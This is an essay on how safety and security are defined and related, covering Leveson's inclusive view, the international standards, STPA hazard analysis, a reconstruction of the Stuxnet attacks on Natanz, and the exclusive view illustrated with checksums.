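# Whether safety and security overlap, and how their definitions shape the problems they are meant to solve

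## What safety and security have been taken to mean

Safety and security both concern preventing harm, and people want both in machines, workplaces, transport and computer systems. In everyday English the words overlap, and few people could say how feeling safe differs from feeling secure. Engineers and regulators usually use "safety" for protection against accidents, such as a brake that fails or a pilot who misreads an instrument, and "security" for protection against attacks, such as theft, sabotage or hacking. But some of the main standards distinguish them differently, many languages have a single word for both, and specialists disagree about whether they are two properties or one.

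In her chapter of *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (2020, edited by Bieder and Pettersen Gould), Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argues that a chemical plant explosion does the same harm whether it follows from a deliberate or an inadvertent act. She also describes an operator who does not close a valve because he or she believes it is already closed. The wrong information may have come from a failed sensor or from a hostile person who supplied it on purpose.

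In a scenario that combines the two examples, a tank is filling with flammable liquid, but the control room display shows the inlet valve closed, so the operator leaves it alone. The tank overflows, vapour spreads across the site and something ignites it. The company calls in safety engineers if the sensor was broken, or the police if an intruder faked the reading. Yet the events from the false reading to the fire are the same in both cases, and it is not obvious whether the company has one kind of problem or two.

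### The basic terms

A *loss* is an outcome that people with a stake in a system want to avoid. At the plant, losses include dead and injured workers, a wrecked tank, a polluted river and months without production. If someone copies the secret recipe for the plant's main product, that is also a loss, even though it causes no physical damage.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions outside it. Here the hazard is flammable vapour outside the tank. Wind may disperse the vapour harmlessly, but in still air a spark from a car on the public road may ignite it. The plant's designers cannot control the wind or the traffic, but they can keep the liquid in the tank. The *system boundary* separates what designers and operators control from what they do not, and Leveson places hazards strictly inside it. In her aviation example, the hazard is the aircraft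 flying too close to the mountain, not the mountain itself, because engineers and pilots can influence where the aircraft flies.

A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a system that someone can use to cause a loss. The plant's control computer would have one if it accepted any valve reading that arrived over the network without checking its source. Leveson treats "vulnerability" as the security field's word for a hazard. At the plant, the two differ slightly, because the vapour is dangerous whatever released it, while the missing check does damage only when someone exploits it.

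A *threat* is somebody who might cause deliberate harm and has a goal and some means, such as a former employee with a grudge and a password that still works. A current employee with the same grudge is also a threat, and would find it easier to do harm. Glesner (2022), in *Safety and security in and through practice*, a thesis based partly on fieldwork at a Belgian nuclear research centre, also reserves the word for malevolent activity.

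*Risk* combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The plant's managers can look up how often valve sensors of this model have failed. They have no such record for the former employee, and people disagree about whether anyone can usefully estimate how likely that person is to act.

### Two choices in every definition

Anyone who defines safety or security chooses which losses count and which causes count, often without separating the two choices.

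Industries differ widely in which losses they count. Leveson notes that some count only events that kill or injure people, while commercial aviation has historically counted the loss of aircraft hulls. An explosion at an empty plant is not a safety matter if only deaths and injuries count, but it is if property damage counts too. The copied recipe is included only if the definition also covers information or business harm.

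Definitions of safety are "inclusive" or "exclusive" depending on which causes of loss they cover. An inclusive definition counts a loss as a safety matter whatever caused it, so security falls within safety. Leveson's definition, freedom from losses, is inclusive. An exclusive definition separates the two, usually by assigning accidental causes to safety and deliberate causes to security. Under that definition, the explosion would move from safety to security once investigators found traces of an intruder. Either kind of definition can cover a narrow or wide range of losses. A regulator concerned only with deaths can use an inclusive definition by counting deaths from sabotage as well as corrosion, and a company concerned with everything from burns to stolen files can use an exclusive one by assigning accidents and attacks to different departments.

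People who separate safety from security by cause have to decide where to draw the line. Academic definitions often draw it at intent, as Jore (2019) observes in *The conceptual and scientific demarcation of security in contrast to safety*. But an act can be intentional without being malicious, or meant to harm. For example, a night-shift operator might deliberately switch off a tank's high-level alarm because it keeps going off for no reason, wishing nobody ill. Drawing the line at intent would classify the resulting explosion as a security problem, which few people would accept, whereas drawing it at malice would classify it as a safety problem. Glesner credits Jore with settling on malice and adopts the same line.

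Another distinction, which Bieder and Pettersen Gould describe in their introduction, is based on the direction of harm rather than intent. Safety is the ability of a system not to harm its environment, and security is the ability of the environment not to harm the system. This works well for a burglary or a leaking pipe. But in the case of the faked valve reading, the intruder first harmed the plant and the plant then harmed its neighbours, so the explosion was a failure of both security and safety. The company therefore cannot use this distinction to decide which department should have prevented it.

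### Definitions in the main standards

ISO and IEC, the two bodies that publish most international technical standards, define safety in Guide 51, which they wrote for the committees that draft safety standards. The current text is the third edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which ISO/IEC reviewed and confirmed in July 2025. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The other definitions in the guide supply the content:

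- Harm covers people who are hurt or fall ill, and also damaged property and a damaged environment.
- A hazard is a potential source of harm. This is looser than Leveson's usage, since the flammable liquid would count as a hazard while still in the tank.
- Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.
- Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, on the basis of the current values of society.

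Under this definition, a plant is safe if an explosion is unlikely enough, given how bad it would be, for society to tolerate the remaining risk. Nothing is absolutely safe, and readers may take "safety" as a promise that no risk remains, so the guide advises drafters to avoid the word where they can and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". The first edition of the ISO/IEC guide worded the definition differently, as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", but set the same threshold.

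Guide 51 covers harm to people, property and the environment, which leaves out the stolen recipe. Its definition does not restrict the causes of harm. If an intruder's false reading burns down the plant, people suffer harm in the guide's sense, so the definition is inclusive as written. It may not have been written with intruders in mind, though. Guide 51 asks committees to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour, and its examples of users are children, elderly people and people with disabilities.

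Security has no equally general definition. The best-known one covers only information and comes from the ISO/IEC 27000 standard. The sixth edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), replaced the 2018 edition in July 2026. Older literature often cites 27000 as the field's dictionary, but according to its foreword it is "no longer a terminology document", and it keeps only the definitions its own overview needs. The final draft of the sixth edition defines information security as the preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people or processes. Integrity means that it is accurate and complete, and availability means that authorised users can access and use it when they need it. A copied recipe is a failure of confidentiality, the false valve reading a failure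 of integrity, and a control-room screen that freezes during the overflow a failure of availability.

The draft's list of threats includes espionage, sabotage and vandalism, as well as human error, fire, flood and climate change. ISO and IEC use "threat" more widely than Glesner does, so a river that floods the plant's server room is an information security problem even though no one attacked the plant.

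The two standards cover different losses, but neither specifies what causes them, so neither definition contains the usual distinction between accidents and attacks. The definitions also overlap: the false valve reading is a failure of integrity under 27000 and, once the vapour ignites, a source of harm under Guide 51.

The nuclear industry uses the contrast to define only one of the two words. The 2022 glossary of the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines nuclear security by cause, as preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or intentional unauthorised acts involving nuclear or other radioactive material or the places that hold it. It defines nuclear safety by harm, as protecting workers, the public and the environment from undue radiation risks, with a note that the harm counts "whatever the cause". Sabotage that releases radiation therefore falls under both definitions.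 The agency acknowledges in the glossary that there is "not an exact distinction" between the general terms.

### How the two fields grew apart, and met again

Safety and security are treated as different subjects more because of history than because of how standards are worded. In *An Ontological and Semantic Foundation for Safety and Security Science*, Blokland and Reniers (2019) trace the modern idea of risk to Renaissance overseas trade, where a voyage could make or lose a fortune and insurance developed to cover the losses. Industry adopted the same thinking. According to Glesner, safety became a separate subject through efforts to prevent industrial accidents and insure against them. After the Second World War, nuclear installations and aviation made systems larger and more complex, and engineers came to rely on probabilities. Accidents also began to affect areas outside the factory.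 States developed emergency planning in the 1960s, and the chemical disasters at Seveso in 1976 and Bhopal in 1984, followed by the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986, made industrial safety a concern for whole societies.

Security originally meant protecting the state from foreign armies and from enemies at home, and soldiers and police provided it. Glesner dates the term's political use to the Treaty of Westphalia in 1648, where the German word *Sicherheit* referred to the security of nations, and traces it to France and England at the end of the eighteenth century. Bieder and Pettersen Gould write that until the end of the Cold War, security concerned civilian companies mainly where they contributed to a country's military defence.

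The safety and security professions have developed different habits, and they differ most over secrecy. Safety specialists want accident reports to circulate so that other plants do not repeat the same mistake. Security specialists have reason to keep their findings confidential, since publishing a weakness also helps attackers. Bieder and Pettersen Gould find the same split in research, where safety work aims for as much openness as possible and security work may have to stay unpublished.

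The attacks of 11 September 2001 brought the fields together. Before then, managers and regulators of hazardous industries had worried little about deliberate attack. The United States set up its Transportation Security Administration under a law of November 2001, and European countries made similar changes. In the nuclear field, as Glesner recounts, writers pointed out that one of the hijacked aircraft might have flown into the Three Mile Island power station, and that an attack on a reactor could do as much damage as the worst accidents. Safety engineers had studied those consequences for decades, but the idea of an adversary who might want to cause them was new to them.

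Computers also brought safety and security together. Leveson dates the spread of software in critical systems from around 1980. Once these systems were connected to the outside world, someone could operate a valve or a motor remotely. The Stuxnet worm, malicious software aimed at Iran's nuclear programme, damaged centrifuges by making them spin too fast, which a programming error could also have done.

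### One word in many languages

The distinction between safety and security looks more natural in English than in languages that use one word for both. German *Sicherheit* and Swedish *säkerhet* each cover both ideas, and Blokland and Reniers also list Spanish, Italian, Russian and Chinese as languages with one word. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), shows that the Chinese word, *anquan*, appears both in the national standards on functional safety, which deal with failures of electronic control systems, and in those on information security. French has two words, *sécurité* and *sûreté*, but does not use them the way English uses "safety" and "security". The official French titles of Guide 51 and ISO/IEC 27000 both use *sécurité*.

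None of this proves that safety and security are the same idea. As Zhao says, Chinese engineers know the difference well, and they express it with compound words or infer it from context. Zhao still wants a separate word for security, *anbao*, arguing that the shared word leads to engineering mistakes. That argument depends on what definitions are for.

Writers on safety and security hold one of three views of how the two relate. In the inclusive view, security is the part of safety that deals with intruders, so a plant explosion is a safety matter whether a sensor broke or an intruder faked the reading. In the exclusive view, the broken sensor and the intruder are different problems that require different knowledge and methods, even when they cause the same explosion. In the middle view, safety and security are two properties, and specialists should analyse them separately but coordinate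 the work so that a measure taken for one does not defeat the other.

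## The inclusive position, in which safety means freedom from any loss

*Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Leveson, 2020) makes the best-known case for the inclusive view. Leveson defines safety as freedom from accidents, and an accident as any undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss. The system's stakeholders decide which outcomes count as losses. Her own list includes death, injury, property damage, pollution, failed missions, and business harm such as a damaged reputation or a delayed product launch. She traces the definition to the American defence industry after the Second World War.

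The definition lists outcomes without limiting their causes, and people can deliberately cause every outcome on the list. Losses from deliberate acts are therefore already safety losses, and anyone who wants to keep security separate has to add an exception to the definition.

Safety engineers look for the hazards that lead to a loss, and then for *causal scenarios*, the combinations of events and conditions that could produce each hazard. They already list escaped vapour as a hazard, and the intruder's false reading is one more scenario that could produce it. Intent, Leveson writes, "simply adds some additional causal scenarios", and engineers can use the same techniques to find and prevent all of them.

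### The wording and its later changes

Leveson's definition of an accident varies in a way that matters for attacks. In the 2020 chapter, an accident is undesired *or* unplanned. In two sets of lecture slides, *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity* and *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (2024), it is undesired *and* unplanned. Attackers plan their attacks, so a strict reading of the slides could exclude all of them. Leveson rules out that reading by adding in both sets that the definition includes intentional losses. The definition can include them if the plans and wishes that matter are those of the system's stakeholders. The intruder planned and wanted the fire at the tank, but the company did neither, so for the company it was an accident in Leveson's sense, though few people would use the word that way in conversation.

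Her appeal to the defence industry also needs a qualification, because the American military's current standard is narrower than her definition. The foreword to the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E) commits the department to protecting people from "accidental" death and injury, and equipment from accidental destruction. The standard's definition of a mishap covers unintentional harm, so an engineer who followed the text literally would not deal with a sabotaged brake.

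In 2024 Leveson added the loss of protected information to her list, which now covers the theft of the chemical plant's recipe. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026), a paper on healthcare, defines safety as freedom from *unacceptable* losses. The similar ISO/IEC definition, freedom from risk that is not tolerable, depends on how much risk society will accept, and risk includes probability. Leveson has stakeholders name the outcomes they refuse to accept, and engineers then try to eliminate or control the hazards that lead to them. She can therefore include attacks without first estimating how likely they are.

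This reasoning does not require the wider word to be "safety". The online systems engineering handbook SEBoK gives "security" the inclusive definition instead. According to its *System Security* article, a secure system delivers what its users need despite both intentional and unintentional "forms of adversity", so a worn-out sensor is a security matter. The engineers at the tank would have much the same task under Leveson's definition as under SEBoK's, though it would have a different name. The inclusive position is therefore better understood as the claim that one property is enough than as a claim about which field should absorb the other.

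### Hazards inside the boundary, attackers outside

Much of Leveson's case depends on her decision to place hazards inside the system boundary. Because she counts the aircraft's closeness to the mountain as the hazard, every hazard on a designer's list is something that somebody on the project can change. Engineers cannot calm a storm, but they can strengthen the aircraft to withstand it, or the airline can keep the aircraft away.

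The chemical plant's engineers cannot control an intruder's motives, his skill or the night he chooses, any more than they could control a mountain or a storm. They can control whether one false reading is enough to overfill a tank. Leveson's definition of a hazard also requires them to assume the worst about conditions outside the system boundary, and an intelligent enemy is close to the worst case. Escaped vapour might drift away harmlessly on most nights, but an intruder can wait for a still night and light it. Keeping the vapour in the tank protects against both accidental ignition and an intruder.

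William Young, an American Air Force officer, developed this idea into a programme for security. In *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory*, Young and Leveson (2014) criticise security specialists for beginning with tactics, such as guarding networks against particular attackers. The specialists have to guess who will attack, with what skills and by what route, and barriers built against the wrong attacker may do nothing. Young and Leveson would begin with strategy. At a nuclear power station, they would start from a few unacceptable outcomes, such as a release of radioactivity or a halt in power production, and work down to the system states that could lead to them. They expect to find far fewer vulnerabilities than threats. Controlling a vulnerability also protects the plant from attackers nobody had thought of, including its own employees.

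Young and Leveson would still have analysts study threats, but later, once they know which parts of the system matter. They say their approach adds to traditional security thinking without discarding it. In their description of the present division of work, safety experts deal with the unintentional actions of benevolent people, and security experts deal with the intentional actions of malevolent ones. The night-shift operator who silences a nuisance alarm fits neither description. Under an inclusive definition, nobody needs to decide whether his action is a safety or a security matter before dealing with the silenced alarm.

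Employees also complicate the boundary between a system and its environment, because an operator with a grudge is part of the system, unlike the mountain. Leveson's position still covers him, because the hazard is the overfilled tank, and an angry operator can overfill it just as a confused one can. The comparison with weather fits him less well, because a plant cannot keep its own operators at a safe distance.

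### Why a safe system need not be a reliable one

Many safety engineers have treated safety as a matter of reliability, and Leveson thinks this is the main obstacle to progress in both fields. A component is reliable if it meets its requirements. When machines were simple and electromechanical, designers could test them thoroughly and most remaining accidents came from parts that broke, so reliability was a convenient stand-in for safety. Engineers built their standard methods around it, including fault tree analysis, in which they start from an accident and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

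Leveson uses the example of a gun to distinguish safety from reliability. Firing a reliable gun in an empty desert is safe if the shooter points it away from himself. If he fires it in a crowded shopping mall, the gun is just as reliable but people are in danger, because safety depends on the surroundings in a way that reliability does not. An unreliable part can also be safe, since it can break repeatedly without hurting anyone if engineers have planned for it.

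Software can cause a loss even when it meets its requirements and no part fails. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent and sensors in its legs to detect the ground. When the legs unfolded, the sensors produced a brief false signal. Engineers expected this signal but did not include it in the software requirements. The software therefore registered a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

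In a second case from the handbook, a rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When drivers took the cars onto ferries and switched off the engines, the ferries' motion triggered the devices. They worked as designed and disabled all of the cars, which blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived. Neither a team studying car theft nor one studying ferry breakdowns would have had much reason to consider what the devices would do on a ferry.

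These cases matter to the inclusive position because attackers often do not need to break anything either. A motor that speeds up on a forged command is still working reliably. Engineers who search only for failures will miss the forged command for the same reason they miss the lander's unfolding legs. If they also look for working parts that do the wrong thing, their search can cover attacks. This is a better argument for joining the fields than the definition alone, because it gives safety engineers a reason to change their methods even if they have never worried about an intruder.

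### Stuxnet as a problem of speed control

Leveson's main example of a deliberate loss is the Stuxnet worm. Her chapter describes the loss as damage to "the reactor (specifically, the centrifuges)", which runs two kinds of plant together. The centrifuges were at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium by spinning it as a gas in tall, thin rotors. Enrichment takes place before the uranium goes into a reactor, and Stuxnet did not attack one. The slip does not affect her reasoning, which goes as follows:

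- The loss is damage to the centrifuges.
- The hazard, or vulnerability, is that the centrifuges spin too fast.
- The constraint that engineers must enforce is that the centrifuges never exceed a maximum speed.
- The unsafe command is an order to speed up when they are already at the maximum.
- One possible cause is that the operator or the control software has the wrong speed on record, through a mistake or because somebody falsified it.
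- Suitable controls are a mechanical limiter, which physically prevents excess speed, or an analogue speed gauge.

Intent appears only in the fifth item and does not affect the sixth. Leveson concludes that the most effective controls are the same for errors and attacks.

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs the attack in enough detail to test that conclusion, using an analysis of the code and evidence about the plant. The centrifuges normally ran at 63,000 revolutions per minute. In one attack sequence, the code raised this to 84,600, about a third faster, for fifteen minutes. Leveson's conclusion holds for this sequence, because a mechanical limiter set slightly above the normal speed would have prevented the overspeed. The limiter would also have worked if a programmer's mistake had produced the same number, since it responds to the rotor's speed whatever the source of the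 command.

About a month later, the code ran a different sequence. It slowed the centrifuges to 120 revolutions per minute, almost a standstill, and then brought them back to normal speed. Every rotor of this type vibrates at certain critical speeds and can break each time it passes through them. The centrifuges never exceeded their maximum speed, so the limiter would not have been triggered. Engineers would also have needed to constrain how often and in what circumstances the machines slow down and restart.

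An earlier version of Stuxnet raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges instead of changing their speed. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), it closed 330 valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a *cascade*, a group of centrifuges connected by pipes. Gas kept flowing in, and the pressure rose in the centrifuges that remained open. If it rose far enough, the gas would solidify on the spinning rotors and wreck them. The valves were part of the plant's emergency system, meant to seal off a crashing centrifuge before it damaged its neighbours. Langner adds that the code kept the relief valves shut, probably by corrupting the calibration of the pressure sensors, and replayed 21 seconds of normal readings to the control room.

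These problems with Leveson's example don't refute her method. A full analysis of the plant would list excess pressure as a hazard and record "close the isolation valves while the centrifuges are healthy" as an unsafe command. But the analysts would have to think of that command. A faulty vibration sensor might close the isolation valves on one centrifuge. An analyst thinking only of accidents could easily judge that tolerable, and would have little reason to imagine the valves closing on 110 centrifuges while the relief valves stayed shut and the screens showed nothing unusual.

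Langner's findings also correct the cause that Young and Leveson suggest, which is that the controller had the centrifuges' speed wrong and therefore ordered an increase. In the speed attack, the malicious code suspended the legitimate control program and gave the orders itself. Only the pressure attack left the legitimate program running and fed it false, replayed readings. Leveson's hazard and constraint still hold, because they do not depend on how the command came about.

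Whether an error and an attack call for the same control depends partly on how engineers build that control. *Protecting an Industrial AC Drive Application against Cyber Sabotage* (Pentzin, 2013), a master's thesis for the equipment maker ABB, reports that Stuxnet disabled the protective functions in the drives, the electronic units that set the motors' speed. Pentzin examined three modern drives for use with industrial centrifuges that separate solids from liquids. By default, anyone who could reach the drives over the network could change all their settings without identifying themselves. A password could protect the safety settings, however, and Pentzin judged that with this protection a built-in speed limit was a workable defence against sabotage. A software limit is enough to guard against a programming slip, which leaves the limit in place, but it also needs the password to stop an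 attacker from switching it off first. Leveson's limiter does not have this problem because it is mechanical.

The example also favours her in other ways. The danger in the speed attack depends on one physical quantity with a known maximum, which nobody has a legitimate reason to exceed. A device outside the computer network can enforce that maximum, and stopping a centrifuge is much less dangerous than stopping an aircraft engine in flight. The stolen recipe has none of these features. People at the plant need to read the recipe every day, no physical limit separates proper from improper reading, and the usual protections, such as encryption, don't help with a broken sensor.

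Natanz supports the inclusive view in a way Leveson does not mention. The centrifuges were an obsolete design, and they broke so often that Iran had built the plant to keep running while engineers replaced them. During the first phase of operation, up to 20 per cent crashed. The Institute for Science and International Security notes that this roughly matches the damage the valve attack could have done, but that incompetent operation could also explain it. An engineer could not have told from the broken rotors whether the problem was one of safety or security, and would have needed to protect the remaining ones either way.

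### STAMP, a theory of accidents as failures of control

Leveson's method rests on a theory of why losses happen, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). The older theory treats an accident as a chain of events. In an example from the handbook, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments injure someone. Engineers prevent the injury by breaking the chain, for instance with thicker metal or a barrier around the tank. In doing so, they assume they can study each link separately and then combine the results. Leveson and Thomas argue that this assumption no longer holds for systems full of software, where parts affect one another in ways that can't be seen by examining each part alone.

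STAMP replaces the chain with a control loop. A *controller*, which may be a person or a computer, issues commands to a process and receives feedback on what the process is doing. The controller chooses its commands using a *process model*, a record of the process's state, which is a mental picture for a person and may be a few stored values for a computer. Losses happen when the controllers fail to keep the system within its safety constraints, often because a process model no longer matches the process's actual state.

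The overflowing tank fits this pattern. The operator is the controller, the display provides feedback, and the constraint is that liquid must stay in the tank. The operator believes the valve is closed, so he does not command it to close. A failed sensor and an intruder's false signal both lead to the same mismatch between his belief and the actual state of the plant. The theory describes this mismatch without reference to anyone's motives, so it applies to an attack without modification.

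Controllers also include managers, who control operators through training and procedures, and regulators, who control companies through inspections. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, illustrates this with the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands, which broken parts do little to explain. During a restart, an automatic system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, the chimney where a plant burns off waste gas. The system worked as designed, but it also trapped gas in a reactor where pressure was rising from a chemical reaction that everyone at the plant believed to be impossible. Tests had once shown that the catalyst was harmless, but nobody had repeated them after its composition changed. Inspectors mainly checked that the company had the right documents.

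STAMP leads Leveson to measure risk by how well a system's controls can enforce the constraints, whereas most engineers would combine the probability of failures with their severity. An analyst can then examine what an employee with a grudge could do without first estimating how likely an employee is to have one.

### STPA applied to an aircraft's wheel brakes

Analysts use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to apply STAMP to a system before anything has gone wrong. STPA has four steps, which Leveson demonstrates in the 2020 chapter using the brakes that slow an aircraft on the ground.

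The stakeholders first list the losses, which here would include deaths and a wrecked aircraft. The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to those losses. One braking hazard is that the aircraft slows too little after landing, during an abandoned take-off or while taxiing. Another is that it brakes unevenly and swerves towards an obstacle. A third is that it slows during take-off after passing the speed above which continuing is safer than stopping.

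The analysts draw a diagram, called the control structure, of who and what controls the brakes. The flight crew instruct a computer called the brake system control unit. Before touchdown, when they are busy, they can set it to brake automatically once the aircraft is down. The unit sends commands to the hydraulics, which press the brakes, and receives feedback such as wheel speed. The crew can also brake directly through the hydraulics. The diagram shows functions and information but not physical parts, so analysts can draw it before anyone has designed the hardware.

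**Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts work through four ways in which it could lead to a hazard:

- The controller does not give a command that safety requires.
- The controller gives a command that is dangerous in the circumstances.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or continues for too long.

Each entry has a fixed form. *UCA(Unsafe Control Action)の識別のコツ* (2025), a guide to this step from the Japanese embedded-systems association JASA, splits an example from the handbook into five parts. The automatic brake (the source) provides (the type) a brake command (the action) during a normal take-off (the context), which leads to the hazard of slowing down too late in the run (the link). The context matters most, because the same brake command can be dangerous or essential depending on the situation.

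Leveson traces the opposite error further than any other entry. In this case, the control unit does not give the brake command even though the crew have set the automatic brake and the aircraft is rolling along the runway after landing.

Finally, the analysts identify causal scenarios, the ways each unsafe action could come about. The control unit might wrongly register that the aircraft has already stopped if the anti-skid system briefly lets a wheel reading fall to zero. It might also register that the aircraft is still in the air, because wheels can skim over water on a wet runway without turning, and a crosswind can keep the weight off one side of the landing gear.

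A real accident happened in almost the same way when an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. Its wheels skimmed over the water, so the software did not register a landing. A protective feature that stops pilots from using reverse thrust in the air therefore stopped them from using it after they had landed. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. Leveson uses the case to show that a protective feature can lead to a loss even when every component behaves as designed.

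The analysts must also cover the reverse problem, in which the control unit gives the right command but the aircraft does not slow. The hydraulics may have lost pressure, or an earlier command may have switched the brakes to an alternative mode that bypasses the unit.

The analysts consider security only in the last step, when they go back over the scenarios and ask how an adversary could interfere with the information and commands in each. The table pairs accidental causes from Leveson's example with the deliberate ones she adds.

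| What goes wrong | Accidental cause | Cause an adversary adds |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed appears too low for a landing | Wheels skim over a wet runway | Someone sends false wheel-speed readings |
| The reading arrives late | Software that smooths the signal delays it | Someone floods the system with traffic |
| The correct reading never arrives | A wheel-speed sensor fails | Someone blocks the signal or cuts the sensor's power |
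| The unit commands braking but the brakes do not engage | An earlier command switched the brakes to another mode | Someone injects a command that switches the mode |

The table makes Leveson's claim look modest and plausible. Each attack in it ends in an unsafe action that the analysts had already identified, so the security work builds on analysis they had already done. A team that started with a list of possible hackers might never have considered the alternative braking mode.

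The remedies are less alike than the causes. A second wheel-speed sensor helps when the first fails, but much less against an attacker who can falsify both. A cryptographic check on the source of each reading stops the attacker's false readings but doesn't help on a wet runway, where the sensor correctly reports that the wheels are not turning. The crew's direct control of the hydraulics helps in several rows, because a pilot who feels the aircraft failing to slow can brake without knowing why. Leveson's wording allows for this variety, since she says that deliberate causes do not *necessarily* change how designers prevent the unsafe action.

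### Where security enters the procedure

When Young and Leveson presented the security version of STPA in 2014, they called it STPA-Sec and said that it differed from STPA only in the last step, where analysts add intentional actions to the scenarios. By 2026 Leveson was describing STPA itself as covering intentional and unintentional causes without distinguishing between them, so little separated the two methods. If the first three steps are the same and the fourth adds only a question about intentional actions, a safety team that leaves that question out has done an incomplete STPA.

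Describing security as a late addition fits the brake example because the losses there are physical. In the stolen recipe example, security has to be considered from the start. Leveson's extra question covers how an adversary might inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept, or learn information. Someone who only learns an aircraft's wheel speed does not stop it from braking, so disclosure becomes a problem only if the stakeholders listed the loss of secrets in the first step. A team with a background in accidents may not think to ask them about it. Leveson's 2024 list, which includes protected information, handles this better than the chapter does.

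Hazards and vulnerabilities also match more closely at the start of the procedure than at the end. Leveson calls the two "basically equivalent", and overspeeding centrifuges could reasonably be called either. But security specialists mostly use "vulnerability" for smaller things, so they and safety engineers could misunderstand each other if they took her equivalence literally. Langner finds weaknesses at three levels of the Natanz attack: the office computers that spread the code, the industrial controllers it took over, and the fragile rotors it broke. Only the last is close to a hazard in Leveson's sense. The other two would appear in the fourth step of STPA, as parts of scenarios.

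Other researchers have designed a similar method. *SAFE and Secure* describes a different hazard analysis, which separates the immediate effect of an error on a component from the error's cause and uses one set of effects for both faults and attacks. Analysts can then establish what a wrong or missing message would do before they ask who or what was responsible. The inclusive case for studying effects before causes therefore does not depend on accepting STAMP.

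### What the definition settles and what needs evidence

Leveson's definition includes attacks within the scope of safety, so a company that adopts it but leaves sabotage out of its hazard analysis contradicts itself. The definition does not show that safety engineers' methods are good enough to handle attacks as well as accidents, which has to be tested.

She needs results to support the second point. She says that about a hundred comparisons have favoured her approach over traditional ones, but comparisons on accidental losses show little about attacks. In 2014, Young and Leveson wrote that analysts were only beginning to apply STPA-Sec to computer security, that early case studies were promising, and that a formal comparison with teams using traditional security methods was still in progress. They said only that the approach may benefit security as it had benefited safety.

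By 2024 Leveson had a more striking case, from an American defence programme that analysts had examined with STPA before the SolarWinds attack. In that attack, intruders reached many organisations by hiding malicious code in a software supplier's updates. She reports that STPA identified vulnerabilities the attackers later exploited, and that the programme was protected. This is relevant evidence because it concerns real adversaries the analysts had not encountered. But it comes from a single programme with no comparison team, so it cannot show whether a conventional security review would have found the same weaknesses.

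The brake example suggests that the evidence would matter most for judging whether an attack is feasible. STPA can lead a safety engineer with no security training to ask how someone could falsify a wheel-speed reading. Answering that question requires knowing how the aircraft's data network carries messages, what access a mechanic or a supplier has, and what attackers have done elsewhere. An analyst without that knowledge might write "adversary spoofs feedback" in the table and move on without learning whether anyone could carry out the attack.

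## The exclusive position, in which accidents and attacks are different problems

People who define safety and security separately start from the fact that attackers, unlike accidents, adapt to defenses. When engineers replace a worn valve sensor, no other part starts to fail in response. But an intruder who discovers that the plant now checks its valve readings may attack the pump controls instead, or telephone the control room and pretend to be the sensor's manufacturer. Methods that protect a plant well against wear and honest mistakes may therefore do little to stop attackers.

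Zhao, who wants Chinese engineers to use separate words for safety and security, compares how specialists in each field work. Safety engineers analyse hazards and failures. Their evidence includes failure rates and a demonstration that they have covered the hazards. Security engineers analyse assets, attackers and the points where an attacker could get in. They draw attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into the steps that could achieve it, and they have testers try to break in. Their evidence is that they have blocked routes of attack and dealt with weaknesses. Managers need both kinds of evidence, because someone could still forge the signal of a sensor that has not failed in ten years.

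Another difference is that people usually notice an accident at once, while a breach of computer security can continue undetected, as Menon and Vidalis point out. If a thief copies the plant's recipe, for example, the original is still on the server and everything works. Menon and Vidalis connect this difference with the law, which concentrates on prevention in safety and gives more weight to detection and forensics in security. *The Notion of Security Risk* goes further and rejects any use of probability for security.

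Zhao also describes what reviewers might miss if they had only one word for safety and security. In a hypothetical example, the developers of a self-driving car argue that they have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker could defeat this argument by getting past the signature check on software updates and installing a version that changes how the car perceives the road. A reviewer who thinks only of "safety" may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, while one who also has security in mind would ask for a model of the likely attackers, proof that the signature check works and controls on the supply chain. A company with an inclusive definition could put the same items on its checklist, but Zhao argues that people are more likely to ask for them when security has its own name.

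### Noise, forgery and the 32-bit checksum

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025), which applies the exclusive view to AI, illustrates the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a line that sometimes garbles messages. Alice uses a public formula to compute a short number, called a checksum, from the message and sends both to Bob. Bob applies the same formula to the message he receives. If his result differs from Alice's checksum, something changed on the way.

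Suppose the sender is the valve sensor on the tank, the receiver is the control room and the checksum is 32 bits long. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible checksums, so a reading thoroughly scrambled by noise has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of still fitting its checksum. (The usual kind of checksum does even better against small errors, and catches any single burst of interference up to 32 bits long.) If the sensor sends one reading a second and noise scrambles one in a thousand, about 31,500 bad readings arrive each year. The control room accepts one of them roughly every 136,000 years, a rate that few safety engineers would see a reason to improve.

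An intruder who wants the display to show a closed valve can write a false reading and use the same public formula to compute the correct checksum. The control room will accept the reading every time. Lengthening the checksum to 64 bits would cut the risk from noise by another factor of 4.3 billion, but it would not stop the intruder.

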